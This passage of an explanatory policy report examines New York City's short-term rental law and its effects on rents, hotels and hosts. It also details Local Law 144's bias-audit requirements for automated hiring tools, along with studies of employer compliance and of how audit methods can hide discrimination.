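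### Barcelona and Amsterdam

Barcelona plans to go much further than New York. It will not renew the licences of its 10,101 legal tourist flats, which will all expire by November 2028, according to Barna News' *Barcelona's Legal Tourist Flats End by 2028* (2026). El Folio's *Barcelona prevé eliminar sus 10.600 pisos turísticos en 2028* (2026) puts the number at about 10,600 and reports that the city may grant extensions in exceptional cases. In the autumn, Barcelona also changed its city plan so that it can restrict tourist rentals in favour of permanent homes, according to Barna News' *Barcelona Approves Housing Rules to Limit Short-Term Lets* (2026).

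Barcelona expects about 10,000 homes to return to residents when its short-term rental licences end. The licences have not ended yet, so the effect on rents cannot be measured. New York's experience suggests that the effect will depend largely on whether owners can switch to monthly lets.

The plan also faces a dispute over European law. In September 2026 the European Commission proposed new rules on affordable housing. The city says the proposal supports its decision to eliminate tourist flats, as Tot Barcelona's *L'Ajuntament diu que la Comissió Europea avala la decisió d'eliminar els pisos* (2026) reported. Apartur, which represents the owners of tourist flats, says the proposal calls the plan into question because the new rules would set demanding conditions for restricting short-term rentals, according to idealista/news' *Apartur afirma que la norma europea "cuestiona" eliminar pisos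 turísticos en Barcelona* (2026).

According to Moneywise, Amsterdam banned short-term rentals in three districts of its historic centre in July 2020, but the ban was later overturned. It covered a small area and began when the pandemic had already driven tourists away, so it provides little evidence of how a lasting ban would affect rents.

### Hotel prices

Hotels were the most obvious winners in New York, though it is hard to say by how much. The usual figure, that Local Law 18 raised hotel rates by 14.4 percent, comes from a 2024 working paper by Marsella and colleagues. *Special Interests vs. the Public Interest* (Salinger, Latham and colleagues, 2024), a report that Airbnb paid for, cites that paper.

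That estimate looks high, because the average hotel room in the city cost only 12.6 percent more by September 2025 than in 2023, according to Airbnb. If the law had added 14.4 percent, hotel rates would have fallen slightly without it, over two years when most other prices rose. Other things were also pushing hotel prices up. Bisnow noted that the city was using hotel rooms to house migrants and that high building costs and permit rules were limiting new hotels.

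An earlier New York law allows a cleaner comparison. In 2016 the state introduced fines of up to $7,500 for advertising illegal short-term rentals, while New Jersey did nothing similar until 2020. Zeng and Sakakibara compared hotels in New York City with hotels just across the river in New Jersey from 2013 to 2019. UCLA Anderson Review's *What Happens at Hotels When Laws Restrict Airbnbs?* reports that the New York hotels' revenue grew by 3.5 percent more on average. Small and budget hotels, which compete most directly with Airbnb, raised their prices the most. The 2023 law removed far more listings, so its effect was probably larger.

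The average hotel room cost about $336 a night in the year to March 2026, according to EconoTimes' *NYC Keeps Short-Term-Rental Rules as Chesky Seeks Primary-Home Rentals* (2026), up from $320 a year earlier. The prices above $1,000 that made headlines in December 2026 were for single nights around the lighting of the Rockefeller Center Christmas tree.

### Hosts and New Jersey

Salinger and colleagues estimate that hosts lost $197 million after expenses and taxes in the first year of Local Law 18, or about $7,900 for each of 25,000 missing listings, and that visitors spent 2.6 million fewer guest-nights in the city. For this law, they compared Airbnb bookings in the year after it with those in the year before, so they count every other change during that time as an effect of the law. Short-term listings fell by more than 80 percent, however, so the law must still explain most of the drop.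 Airbnb now claims that homeowners lose about $110 million a year.

The evidence is too weak to show whether renters gained more than hosts lost. Roughly 40 percent of New York's rental homes are rent-stabilised, which leaves about 1.3 million whose rents can move freely. If tenants in those homes saved $52 each a year, the total would be about $70 million, less than either estimate of what hosts lost. At the top of Datastream's range they would save about $230 million a year, and at the bottom they would pay $94 million more. Much of the income hosts lost came from short-term rentals that were already illegal.

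Datastream estimates that a lost listing was worth almost six months of the local median income in the poorest fifth of postal areas, where 89 percent of residents are not white, compared with about two months in the richest fifth. A July 2026 report by the Pratt Center for Community Development, a planning group in Brooklyn, concluded that the law "primarily benefits homeowners in low- and moderate-income areas", according to the NYC Mayor's Office of Criminal Justice's *New Research Supports New York City's Short-Term Rental Laws*. These findings seem to conflict, but both can be true, because homeowners in those areas hold many of the registrations, while their neighbours who let a whole floor or house have lost that income.

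Some of the business moved across the Hudson to New Jersey. Datastream found that Airbnb activity in Jersey City and Newark has risen 241 percent since the law took effect, bringing hosts there about $45 million more a year. That is around 15 percent of the $290 million New York's short-term rentals had been grossing annually. Without a comparison with similar cities, it isn't clear how much of the increase would have happened without the law.

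### The fight to loosen the law

OSE rejects the word "ban" and says the law only stops rentals that older rules had already outlawed. The law has largely succeeded in stopping them, since most illegal bookings have left the main sites. But officials also promoted the law as housing policy. In its 2025 announcement, OSE talked of returning rental homes to the market, which Hell Gate described as a central justification for the law. The evidence that the law has achieved this is much weaker.

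Airbnb and the hotel industry both have money at stake. Airbnb, which made $85 million in net revenue from New York in 2022, paid for the Salinger report. Salinger and colleagues say that hotel associations have made large contributions to local officials who can restrict short-term rentals. In *NYC sees record rents, hotel rates as short-term rental law continues*, Airbnb accuses the hotel industry of funding Tenants Not Tourists, a group that opposes any loosening of the law. The Berlin and Irvine studies are the most useful evidence on rents, partly because university and institute economists wrote them.

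In 2025 the Council considered, but did not pass, a bill to let owners of one- and two-family houses host guests while away. The Partnership for New York City, a business group, supported the bill and stressed that it would not let owners keep a second flat empty just for tourists. In *Setting the Record Straight* (Lindsay, 2025), the president of a homeowners' group accused the hotel workers' union of spreading misinformation about the bill. The Community Service Society, an anti-poverty charity, opposed the bill in *Homes, Not Hotels* (Stein, Mironova and colleagues, 2025), arguing that rentals without a host present would push up the price of small houses and reduce the supply of affordable flats.

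The disagreement is about which homes would be let to tourists under the change. A family that lets its house while on holiday doesn't take a home away from tenants, and the Berlin results support that. But a buyer who expects tourist income can pay more for a house than one who doesn't, and the city would have to check whether the owner really lived there. San Francisco, which allows rentals without a host for up to 90 nights a year, has struggled to check this.

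In March 2026 Airbnb asked for a two-month pause in the rules for the football World Cup, and the Council refused. A new bill, Int. 0879-2026, reached committee on April 30 and is still there. It would allow up to four guests in owner-occupied one- and two-family houses, let owners host while away and permit locks on private rooms. On November 30 Airbnb's chief executive, Brian Chesky, asked the city to let people rent out their main homes whenever their leases allow it, and offered to collect the hotel taxes. Mayor Mamdani's administration refused within days (Chu, 2026, *Mamdani's admin shuts down Airbnb CEO's comeback push*).

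## What does New York's bias-audit law for hiring tools require?

New York's rules on drivers' pay and home rentals apply to companies that the city can easily identify, but Local Law 144 leaves each employer or employment agency to work out whether its hiring software counts as an automated employment decision tool (AEDT). The City Council passed the bill in November 2021, and it became law without the mayor's signature. The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) finished writing the detailed rules in April 2023.

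### Does the law cover the program?

A Manhattan office that uses a program to score applicants for an accounting job has to check it against two definitions in DCWP's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023). To meet the first, the program must predict something, such as an applicant's likelihood of success, or sort applicants into groups. A computer must also have determined, at least in part, which inputs to use and how much each one matters. A program that only adds up points assigned by a manager falls outside the definition. *Auditing Work* (2024), a study based on interviews with 16 auditors and other experts, points out that this exempts even weights set by hand in order to discriminate. Ordinary discrimination law would still forbid them.

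The other definition is about how the office uses the program, which must "substantially assist or replace" human judgement. DCWP recognises only three ways of doing this:

- The office relies on the program's output alone.
- It gives the output more weight than any other criterion.
- It uses the output to overrule a conclusion drawn from other factors, including a person's own decision.

The weighting test produces odd results. If a program's score counts for 20 percent of the decision and eight other factors count for 10 percent each, the law covers the program because no other factor counts for as much. If the score counts for 45 percent and an interview for 55 percent, the law doesn't cover the program, even though the score has more than twice the influence it had in the first case. The research institute Data & Society raised cases like these in a letter in DCWP's *Comments Received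 by the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection* (2023). In another letter, Credo AI, which sells software for managing AI risks, said that very few organisations measure how much a score contributes to a human decision.

If a recruiter reads the software's score next to the CV before deciding, whether the law applies depends largely on how the employer describes the process, so two employers using the same program can reach opposite conclusions. The law more clearly applies when software rejects people before anyone has read their applications, because it covers screening at any stage, even if a person makes the final choice.

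### Finding an auditor and the data

The auditor must not have helped build, sell or use the hiring tool, and cannot work for or have a financial interest in the employer or the vendor. The city does not approve auditors or keep a list of them, according to guidance from the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection. The vendor may commission an audit and let its customers link to it, but the employer is responsible for making sure an audit has been done.

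The auditor needs to know the sex and the race or ethnicity of past applicants. DCWP does not allow employers to guess these from names or with software. Auditors interviewed for *Auditing Work* said some employers do so anyway. One client had no data on gender and assumed that its applicants were half men and half women, like the national population.

Normally the audit must use historical data, meaning records from real use of the program. The employer can pool its records with those of other employers, but it can rely entirely on other employers' records only if it has never used the program. If there are too few records for a "statistically significant" audit, the auditor may use test data created or collected for the purpose and must explain why. For example, an employment agency with only six months of records might be able to use test data. DCWP has set no threshold for statistical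 significance and no standards for test data.

Employers that pool their records do not have to be hiring for similar jobs, so the accounting office could post an audit based mostly on warehouse applicants. The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a civil-rights group, told DCWP that a pooled audit is less likely to show how a program affects applicants at one employer. ADP, a payroll and hiring-software company, replied to similar concerns that separate audits would duplicate work and burden small businesses. Both points are reasonable, and a rule could have addressed both by requiring pooled audits to report each employer's own figures when that employer had enough applicants. One auditor told the *Auditing Work* researchers that someone acting in bad faith could "very easily pick rows" that made a client look good.

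### Calculating the ratios

Suppose 1,000 men and 800 women applied to the accounting office, and its program recommended 400 of the men and 240 of the women for interviews. The selection rate is the share of a group that the program moves forward, so it is 40 percent for men and 30 percent for women. Women therefore have an impact ratio of 30 ÷ 40, or 0.75, and men have a ratio of 1.0.

American employers have long judged such numbers by the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb that treats a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of discrimination. Critics call the threshold arbitrary. An employer below it can expect closer scrutiny from regulators and has to justify its method. A higher ratio helps the employer's case but does not protect it from every claim. The office would have reached 0.8 if its program had recommended 256 women, 16 more than it did.

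New York's law uses the impact ratio from federal hiring guidelines but not their four-fifths threshold, so an employer could keep using a hiring tool even if its ratio were 0.25. But the published ratio could become evidence in a discrimination case.

Some programs give everyone a score instead of choosing people. For these, the auditor calculates each group's scoring rate, the share of the group scoring above the median for the whole sample. In DCWP's example, an employer scores 168 applicants for "culture fit", and 54.3 percent of men and 44.7 percent of women score above the median, so the impact ratio for women is 0.82. DCWP's first draft compared average scores, but TruEra, an AI-testing company, pointed out that this caused problems when programs used different scales.

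A ratio based on the median can miss a large gap among top scorers. Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women take a test, and half of each group score above the median, which gives a ratio of 1.0. If the employer then interviews only the top 200, of whom 140 are men, the selection rates are 14 percent for men and 6 percent for women, a ratio of 0.43. Credo AI asked DCWP to require ratios at the 50th, 75th, 90th and 95th percentiles, and said this would take little extra work because auditors would already have the data. DCWP kept only the median.

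The auditor must do these calculations for sex, for race and ethnicity, and for each combination of the two, because a program can treat women and Black applicants reasonably well on average and still reject many Black women. In another of DCWP's examples, with 2,571 applicants, the ratio for women is 0.979 and the lowest ratio for any racial or ethnic group is 0.84. Among the 14 combined groups, the ratio falls to 0.806 for Black men and 0.789 for Native American women.

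That last figure is based on only 17 women, of whom the program selected seven. One more selection would have raised the ratio to 0.90. DCWP therefore lets auditors leave out of the ratios any group that makes up less than 2 percent of the data. In this example they could omit three groups, including the only one with a ratio below 0.8. They must still explain the omission and publish the group's size and selection rate, so readers could calculate the ratio themselves.

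The federal government is withdrawing the standards that New York borrowed. The four-fifths rule comes from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which four federal agencies adopted in 1978. In June 2026 the Justice Department concluded that the guidelines' approach conflicts with Title VII, the main federal law against job discrimination. The Office of Personnel Management (OPM) then dropped the guidelines from its hiring regulations, according to NT Lakis' *OPM Removes Uniform Guidelines References from Federal Hiring Regulations* (2026). The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, has sent a plan to rescind them to the White House for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. The government's regulatory agenda projected that the rescission would take effect in January 2027, the National Law Review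 reported.

Local Law 144 requires audits to test for bias across the groups that employers must report on a federal form called the EEO-1. In July 2026 the EEOC (2026) proposed to end that reporting. If it does, the Council may have to write those groups into the law itself. The audit formula would still apply, because DCWP's rule sets it out in full.

### Publishing, notifying and paying for mistakes

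The accounting office must post the audit's date and results on the jobs section of its website, along with the source of the data, the number of people in each group and the date the office began using the program. It must also state how many people the auditor left out because their sex or race was unknown. The results must stay up for at least six months after the office last uses the program.

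An employer must notify job applicants who live in the city at least ten business days before it uses a hiring tool to assess them. The notice must name the qualifications and characteristics that the tool will assess. The employer can send it by mail or email, or put it in the job advertisement or on its website. If asked, the employer must also explain within 30 days what data it collects, where the data comes from and how long it keeps it, unless its website already does.

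In a comment on DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (Updated)*, the city's page for the rule, NYU Langone Health asked for an exemption from the notice period. The hospital group had received 368,536 applications for 12,796 posts in a year and feared that waiting ten business days would prolong staff shortages. DCWP gave no exemption, but its guidance removes most of the delay. An employer can post one general notice on its website, wait ten business days and then screen applicants for any later job immediately. As a result, applicants who never look at that page may not know that software scored their applications.

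The notice must explain how to request a different selection process or an accommodation, such as an adjustment for a disability. DCWP's rule does not require employers to provide an alternative process, so they can refuse the request unless another law requires them to help. *Auditing Work* therefore overstates this provision when it describes it as a right to opt out.

New York City Council's *A Local Law To amend the administrative code of the city* (2021) sets the fines. An employer owes up to $500 for a first violation and for any others on the same day, and between $500 and $1,500 for each later one. Each day of illegal use is a separate violation, so using an unaudited tool for 30 days could cost up to $44,000. Failing to notify applicants is also a violation. One auditor thought it unclear whether the city could count a separate violation for each applicant. If so, an employer that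 failed to notify 1,800 city residents on its first day of violations could owe $900,000. The city can also go to court to force an employer to comply. However, a state audit found that DCWP rarely looked for violations itself, according to Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*.

If the yearly audit lapses, the office must stop using the program until an auditor has repeated the work.

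### How the rule got narrower

When the Council passed the law, employers' lawyers expected it to apply broadly. Freedberg, Ray and Paretti, in *New York City Enacts Law that Hinders Use of Automated Tools*, warned that it would make using many kinds of hiring software "challenging, if not infeasible". The law excludes tools such as spreadsheets and junk-mail filters, but does not define the phrase "substantially assist or replace".

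DCWP's first draft of the rules, in September 2022, introduced the three-part test. A hearing that November drew about 180 pages of comments, according to the law firm Seyfarth. The second draft, published in December, narrowed the test. The first had covered software that employers used to "overrule or modify" other conclusions, and the second covered only software used to overrule them, so a score that moved an applicant from "maybe" to "probably" no longer counted.

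The second draft also covered only programs that developers had refined with training and testing data. DCWP dropped that condition in the final rule, which therefore covered more programs than the draft did, but it kept the three-part test and left out "modify".

*Auditing Work* counted 46 comments on the second draft, including 13 from civil-society organisations, seven from software developers, six from employment law firms, four from auditing firms and three from job platforms. Labour unions barely took part. Some of the study's authors had sent comments themselves, so they were not neutral observers. The table lists some of the main requests from the second round.

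| Who | Request | Did the final rule grant it? |
|---|---|---|
| US Chamber of Commerce | Cover only software that employers rely on alone | No |
| US Chamber of Commerce and ADP | Let employers or vendors use in-house auditors | No |
| ADP | Delay enforcement for 180 days after adoption | Partly; it began after about three months |
| BABL AI, an auditing firm | Remove the three-part test | No |
| BABL AI and CDT | Publish the number of applicants behind each scoring rate | Yes |
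| TruEra | Keep the median-based scoring rate | Yes |
| TruEra and Sanford Heisler Sharp, a law firm for workers | Restore "modify" | No |
| CDT | Cover any score that is an important or significant factor | No |
| Data & Society | Audit every program that scores applicants | No |

Vendors and employers mostly wanted the law to cover less. ADP welcomed the three-part test because it kept "supplemental uses" of machine learning outside the law. Auditors wanted the law to cover more, which would bring them business because each covered program needs a yearly audit. But they described the market the same way civil-rights groups did. The auditor BABL AI said it was extremely rare for employers to see only a score, let it outweigh everything else or let it overrule people. Data & Society, in its *Response to New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection*, suspected that the rule would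 leave out most job-seekers scored by software.

AHEAD, a coalition of civil-rights and community groups, wrote to Mayor Eric Adams that business interests were pressing for a definition that would exempt almost all common hiring tools. Some auditors who knew about the drafting also told the *Auditing Work* researchers that vendors and large employers had lobbied to weaken the definition.

The public record supports only part of this. The first draft already contained the three-part test before anyone had formally commented on it, and the Chamber failed to narrow it further. DCWP also tightened the rules on auditors, whom the first draft had allowed to work for the same company as long as they had not developed or used the program. This does not rule out private lobbying before September 2022, the period that matters most.

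### What the audit leaves out

The audit covers only sex, race and ethnicity, so a program that marks down everyone over 50 or everyone with a disability could get perfect ratios. Julia Stoyanovich, a computer scientist at New York University, testified to DCWP that age discrimination was the most common theme in readers' responses to an article she had co-written about hiring software. Data & Society cited a test by journalists in which a program that judged personality from video interviews gave different results when candidates wore glasses or a headscarf, or sat in front of a bookshelf. The institute wanted auditors to test for whatever kinds of bias a program's inputs made likely.

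Data on some groups is hard to get. The Future of Privacy Forum, a non-profit, told DCWP that people may not want to disclose a disability, their religion or their sexual orientation. This is a good reason not to require the same calculation for every group, but a weaker objection to tests like the journalists', which changed one detail at a time and did not need personal information about thousands of applicants.

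The audit also doesn't check whether the program can identify good employees. Software that picked applicants at random would score close to 1.0 for every large group. Stoyanovich and her colleagues tested two commercial programs that infer personality from job applications. They found that Crystal often gave different profiles for the same CV in PDF and plain text, and that Humantic AI gave different profiles for a person's CV and LinkedIn page. An audit under Local Law 144 could miss both faults.

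The figures also leave out people who never applied. The law does not cover software that decides who sees a job advertisement, searches a database of CVs or invites people to apply. Stoyanovich described an experiment with simulated web users who differed only in stated gender. Google showed advertisements for a coaching service for highly paid executives 1,852 times to the male group and 318 times to the female group. An employer whose advertisements reached few women could still have an impact ratio of 1.0 for those who applied.

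The audit does not measure the whole hiring process. Credo AI described a program and a human interviewer who each have an impact ratio of 0.81. Each passes the four-fifths rule, but together they produce a ratio of 0.66 (0.81 × 0.81). Human judgement can also correct for a program's bias, so the program's ratio alone may make an employer look better or worse than it is.

### The case for a narrow first law

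One defence of a light law is that hiring without software is worse. A commenter on the city's rulemaking page argued that recruiters glance at a CV for ten seconds, decide on instinct and leave no record of why they rejected the applicant. A strict law might push employers back to hiring this way. But audits need not have this effect, since they would also let a vendor prove that its program was fairer than the recruiters.

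The choice of categories is easier to defend. Even Data & Society agreed that employers understand the federal race and sex categories, almost universally collect data on them and can use them without breaking other laws, although it wanted the city to add more over time. DCWP said it left the standards for test data open so that best practices could develop in a new field. The city placed the duties on local employers because it had limited power over vendors, most of which probably operate from elsewhere.

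Supporters also expected publicity to have some of the effect of a ban. Applicants could avoid an employer with bad results, or use those results in a lawsuit, which the law expressly allows. In *Auditing Work*, several auditors said the law had encouraged clients to adopt better practices. One compared the law to a first pancake, which is always "pretty awful" but has to come before the better ones.

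These are good reasons to start with modest duties, but they do not justify letting employers decide so freely whether the duties apply. Publicity works only if most employers that use such software publish their results, and the three-part test gives an employer with an embarrassing ratio a reason to conclude that its program never outweighed any other factor. *Auditing Work* found only 19 published audits in the law's first six months, five of them from vendors that were not required to publish them.

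## Did employers comply with the bias-audit law, and what did the audits show?

An employer that uses a covered hiring tool must post its audit online, so it should be possible to measure compliance by checking employers' websites. Researchers from Cornell University and Data & Society tried this in autumn 2023 with help from Consumer Reports, and published the results in *Null Compliance* (2024).

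### Searching as an applicant would

The researchers recruited 155 students from a large Cornell lecture course, offering extra credit. After an hour of training, each student investigated one employer and later three more. They spent up to 30 minutes on each, about as long as a dedicated applicant might, searching its website and its LinkedIn and Indeed profiles for a bias audit or a notice about hiring software. The researchers then checked everything the students had recorded as potentially qualifying. Only 31 percent of the documents students marked as possible audits were audits.

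Most of the employers had recently hired Cornell graduates, so the sample leans towards professional jobs. The researchers drew it at random from a list that also included the country's top 100 internship providers and employers whose audits they had found in a pilot search that summer. Including this last group probably raised the count of posted audits.

| Employers | Number | Posted an audit | Posted a notice |
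|---|---|---|---|
| With open jobs in New York City | 267 | 14 (5%) | 12 (4%) |
| Without open jobs in the city | 124 | 4 (3%) | 1 (1%) |
| All | 391 | 18 (5%) | 13 (3%) |

Only 11 employers posted both an audit and a notice. The students did not apply for any jobs, so they could not see notices that employers send only to applicants. This does not explain the missing audits, which employers must post on their websites. Consumer Reports emailed the employers and found two audits that the students had missed.

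The students clicked through an average of 17 pages looking for a notice and 19 looking for an audit, often without finding either. Employers had put notices and audits in page footers, careers FAQs, drop-down menus and PDF files, among privacy notices, diversity statements and financial audits. Some apparent notices said that the employer did not use automated hiring tools. Others said that it did not rely on them alone, which does not exempt an employer from the law. One employer posted an audit but argued in a long disclaimer that the law did not cover its tool.

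The researchers judged that none of the audit reports explained enough to help someone decide whether to apply. Employers do not even have to explain that a group with a lower impact ratio fared worse.

### Why 18 of 391 is not a compliance rate

The researchers could not calculate a compliance rate. They could count the employers that obeyed the law, but they could not tell from employers' websites how many it covered, because each employer decides for itself whether its software is covered. The 18 audits would mean 90 percent compliance if 20 of the 391 employers used covered tools, but 9 percent if 200 did.

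The researchers call this "null compliance", meaning that an outsider cannot tell whether a firm that posts nothing is breaking the law or is not covered by it. They list seven possible reasons for posting nothing, and whether the firm is complying depends on the reason.

| Why an outsider might find nothing | Is the employer obeying the law? |
|---|---|
| It uses no such software | Yes |
| It has decided that its software is not covered | Only if it is right |
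| It sends notices by post or email | Yes for the notice, but the audit must still be online |
| It does not know about the law | No, if its software is covered |
| It is still looking for an auditor | No, if it is already using the software |
| It has an audit and is keeping it private | No, if it is using the software |
| It has posted the documents somewhere obscure | Doubtful, since the audit must be easy to find |

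The researchers' survey did not establish whether employers had complied with the law. Of the 387 employers they contacted, 26 completed it, and 23 of those said the law did not apply to them. Nobody outside the companies could check whether they were right.

*Applied and Filtered* (2026), an audit of Barcelona's public employment agency, describes the 391 employers in the Cornell study as "covered employers", which would make the 5 percent a compliance rate. The Cornell study supports a narrower conclusion, that very few employers posted audits in the law's first months even though hiring software was common. Data & Society was not a neutral observer, because it had asked the city for a much broader law, but the researchers published their archive, so others can check the count.

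### Getting the data

The audit calculation is simple, but auditors interviewed for *Auditing Work* between July 2023 and January 2024 struggled to get the data for it. The law makes the employer responsible for the audit, but the software vendor often holds the records, so auditors and their clients had to persuade vendors that had little obligation to help. Some ran into non-disclosure agreements, and one auditor called the vendor the only "adversarial" party in the process. Vendors often gave auditors controlled access to a limited set of records.

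Clients could be difficult too. One auditor compared their reactions to audit results to the stages of grief: they first said they must have sent the wrong data, then despaired and finally accepted the result. Another had clients who did not collect data on sex or ethnicity and so concluded that their software could not be biased.

A third auditor said that some clients were "frugal" with their data until early results showed a problem, and then gave full access. This may have been honest, since more data makes a ratio more reliable. But if clients add data only after a bad result, auditors recheck only the bad results. The law does little to prevent this because it barely specifies how auditors should choose the data.

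The people doing this work disagreed about what an auditor was. Some prepared companies for an audit, some calculated the ratios, some advised on how to fix problems, and others certified that someone else had done the audit properly. Two interviewees noted that the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, a 2002 federal law on corporate accounting, bars financial auditors from selling certain other services to the companies they audit. Another said, in effect, that the work overlaps because helping clients organise their data made a better audit possible. Two said that broader advice on responsible AI paid better than audits, which gives a firm a reason to stay on good terms with the client it is checking.

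Some employers had another of their own departments do early audits, according to the interviews in *Auditing Work*. The city's final rule does not allow this.

### Audits that employers paid for and did not publish

*Null Compliance*, which draws on the same interviews, reports that several auditors said they had clients who paid for an audit of a covered tool and then declined to post it. Auditors also said that many, and perhaps most, tools on the market fall short of the 0.8 impact ratio in the federal four-fifths rule.

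The published audits look very different. The 18 reports included duplicates, leaving 13 distinct ones with 386 impact ratios. Only nine ratios, about 2 percent, were below 0.8. The most likely explanation for the difference is that employers with poor results kept them private, though the auditors may have exaggerated the problem or the published ratios may be wrong. One employer took its report down before the study began. An archived copy shows ratios below 0.8 in two demographic categories, and the employer did not reply when the researchers asked about it.

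An employer's lawyers could reasonably advise against publishing. The city can fine an employer at most about $550,000 a year for a single continuing violation, and a federal discrimination case can cost much more. A posted ratio of 0.7 could become evidence in such a case, and no federal agency had promised to protect employers that published bad results under a local law. In *Auditing Work*, nine interviewees described the four-fifths rule as a flawed target that they still had to address for their clients.

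The law therefore gives employers an incentive to publish good results and withhold bad ones. The federal government has withdrawn the guidelines behind the four-fifths rule, which may make publishing less risky, but applicants can still sue.

### What the published audits contained

A team led by the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) gathered a larger collection for *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025), which covers every audit they could find from July 2023 to early November 2024. The search took hundreds of hours, partly because the city keeps no central list. They found 44 reports containing 116 audits, counting each tool and job position separately. Thirty-one organisations, including some software vendors, had posted them. About 2 percent of Fortune 500 companies had an audit, whereas an industry report found that more than 98 percent use software to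 track applicants. Much of that software may fall outside the law, so this comparison is not a compliance rate either.

In 53 percent of the audits, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8. This figure counts audits, while the Cornell study's figure of nine low ratios out of 386 counts individual ratios. A full audit has up to 23 ratios: two for sex, seven for race and ethnicity, and 14 for the combinations. If each ratio had a 3 percent chance of being below 0.8, independently of the others, about half of all full audits would contain at least one. All the low ratios Gerchick and colleagues found involved race or a combination of race and sex, not sex alone. Many probably came from small groups, where a few decisions can change the ratio a lot.

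More than half of the audits also contained a ratio above 1, which should be impossible because the law divides each group's rate by the highest group's rate. Auditors had interpreted the rule differently, for instance on whether a very small group could be the comparison group, so two reports can show different ratios for identical hiring results.

#### Real, invented and borrowed data

Three-quarters of the reports used records of real applicants, 16 percent used test data, and the researchers could not identify the source in the rest. One auditor produced the test scores with a random-number function. Random scores favour no group except by chance, so the ratios calculated from them provide no information about the hiring software. In another report, the test data gave every group an identical selection rate.

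The law lets employers pool their real records with those of other companies, so readers often could not tell how much of an employer's audit, if any, concerned its own applicants. The reports that JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington posted on their websites about tools from HireVue, a large hiring-software vendor, appeared to contain some of the same results. Pooling is a plausible reason, but the reports did not explain the overlap.

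#### Applicants of unknown race or sex

In 83 percent of the audits, the auditor left some applicants out of the ratios because their race or sex was unknown. Several audits left out far more people than they counted. Suppose a tool recommends 50 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women, so the women's ratio is 0.9. Another 50 applicants did not give their sex. If all 50 were women and the tool rejected them, the women's selection rate would be 45 out of 150, or 30 percent, and the ratio would fall to 0.6. If the tool recommended all 50 instead, the ratio would rise to 1.27.

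Gerchick and colleagues did this calculation for the published audits that gave the number of missing applicants. In the worst case, 70 percent of the ratios could be below 0.8. This is unrealistic because the missing applicants are unlikely to all belong to one group. The figure was 28 percent when the researchers assumed that the missing applicants had the same mix of race and sex as everyone else. An auditor could narrow the range by publishing how many of the missing applicants the tool selected, but the law does not require it.

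Companies advertised their results despite these gaps. One auditor gave tools a "pass" on various standards even when it lacked demographic data for the vast majority of applicants. The researchers found no published audit in which that auditor had failed a tool on any standard. One vendor said its audit had ensured that its screening features were "not influenced by any biases", although the public audit did not give the number of applicants in each group.

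### How pooling hides a gap

Even an accurate audit with complete data can miss a large difference between groups if it combines results for several jobs, such as a warehouse job and a finance job whose applicants are screened by the same vendor's software.

| Job | Black applicants recommended | White applicants recommended | Lower impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse | 60 of 100 | 40 of 100 | 0.67 (White applicants) |
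| Finance | 30 of 100 | 50 of 100 | 0.60 (Black applicants) |
| Both jobs pooled | 90 of 200 | 90 of 200 | 1.00 |

The pooled audit would show perfect equality, even though neither job meets the four-fifths rule. The same software favouring Black applicants at a warehouse does little to help a Black applicant for the finance job.

Combining results across jobs can hide most of a gap even when the same group is favored in each job. Suppose the warehouse software recommends 80 percent of White applicants and 60 percent of Black applicants, while the finance software recommends 40 percent and 30 percent. The ratio of the Black rate to the White rate is 0.75 for both jobs. If 900 of 1,000 Black applicants but only 500 of 1,000 White applicants apply for the warehouse job, the software recommends 570 Black applicants and 600 White applicants overall, a ratio of 0.95. The combined ratio is higher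 because more of the Black applicants applied for the job with the higher recommendation rates.

*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) found the same effect in 4.2 million real applications to 1,746 positions at 156 employers, from December 2018 to December 2022. The applicants had all played online games run by the vendor pymetrics, whose software compared their play with that of current employees and either recommended them or did not. Pymetrics had tried to remove bias from its models.

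Across all positions, the software recommended 58.3 percent of White applicants, 56.8 percent of Hispanic applicants, 53.3 percent of Asian applicants and 52.5 percent of Black applicants. The lowest impact ratio was therefore 0.90. Among individual positions with enough data, 10.6 percent had a ratio below 0.8 for Black applicants and a difference too large to attribute to chance. These positions received 25.9 percent of all applications from Black applicants. For Asian applicants, the figures were 5.3 percent of positions and 14.7 percent of applications.

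If the software had recommended Black and Asian applicants for those positions at the same rate as the most-selected group, about 40,800 more of their applications would have gone forward. Stanford HAI's summary, *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* (2026), mistakenly presents the 26 and 15 percent as shares of applicants. According to the paper, 30.7 percent of Black applicants applied to at least one of the positions with a gap.

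These were not audits under Local Law 144, and the data end before the city began enforcing it. The data come from one vendor, whose games may not behave like software that reads CVs, and only about 40 percent of applicants gave their race. A ratio below 0.8 is not illegal in itself. But the study shows that the kind of calculation the law accepts can miss gaps affecting a quarter of a group's applications. Bommasani and colleagues note that the city's own worked example seems to merge all the data from several employers.

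*Applied and Filtered* gives similar evidence for sex. Women were 51.5 percent of the people registered with Barcelona's employment agency and 49.8 percent of those hired, a difference that was not statistically significant. But for shortlisting alone, the impact ratio was 0.786 for mid-salary jobs and 0.758 for full-time jobs.

Auditing every position separately would not fully solve the problem. Only 772 of the 1,746 pymetrics positions had enough data on Black applicants for the Stanford analysis, so a law requiring a ratio for every position would produce many unreliable ones. With hundreds of positions, some ratios would also fall below 0.8 by chance. Before the researchers corrected for this, 17.6 percent of positions showed a gap for Black applicants, compared with 10.6 percent afterward. Requiring separate ratios only for positions with many applicants would reduce both problems.

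Neither kind of audit would detect another problem in the pymetrics data. Of the people who applied to four positions, 10 percent got no recommendation, and of those who applied to ten, 4 percent got none. Both rates were higher than they would have been if the decisions for each position had been independent. In an earlier experiment with 83,000 made-up applications to 108 large companies, total rejection was no more common than expected by chance. An impact ratio compares groups at one stage of hiring, so it can't show whether one vendor's software keeps rejecting the same people.

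### Did the audits or notices change anything?

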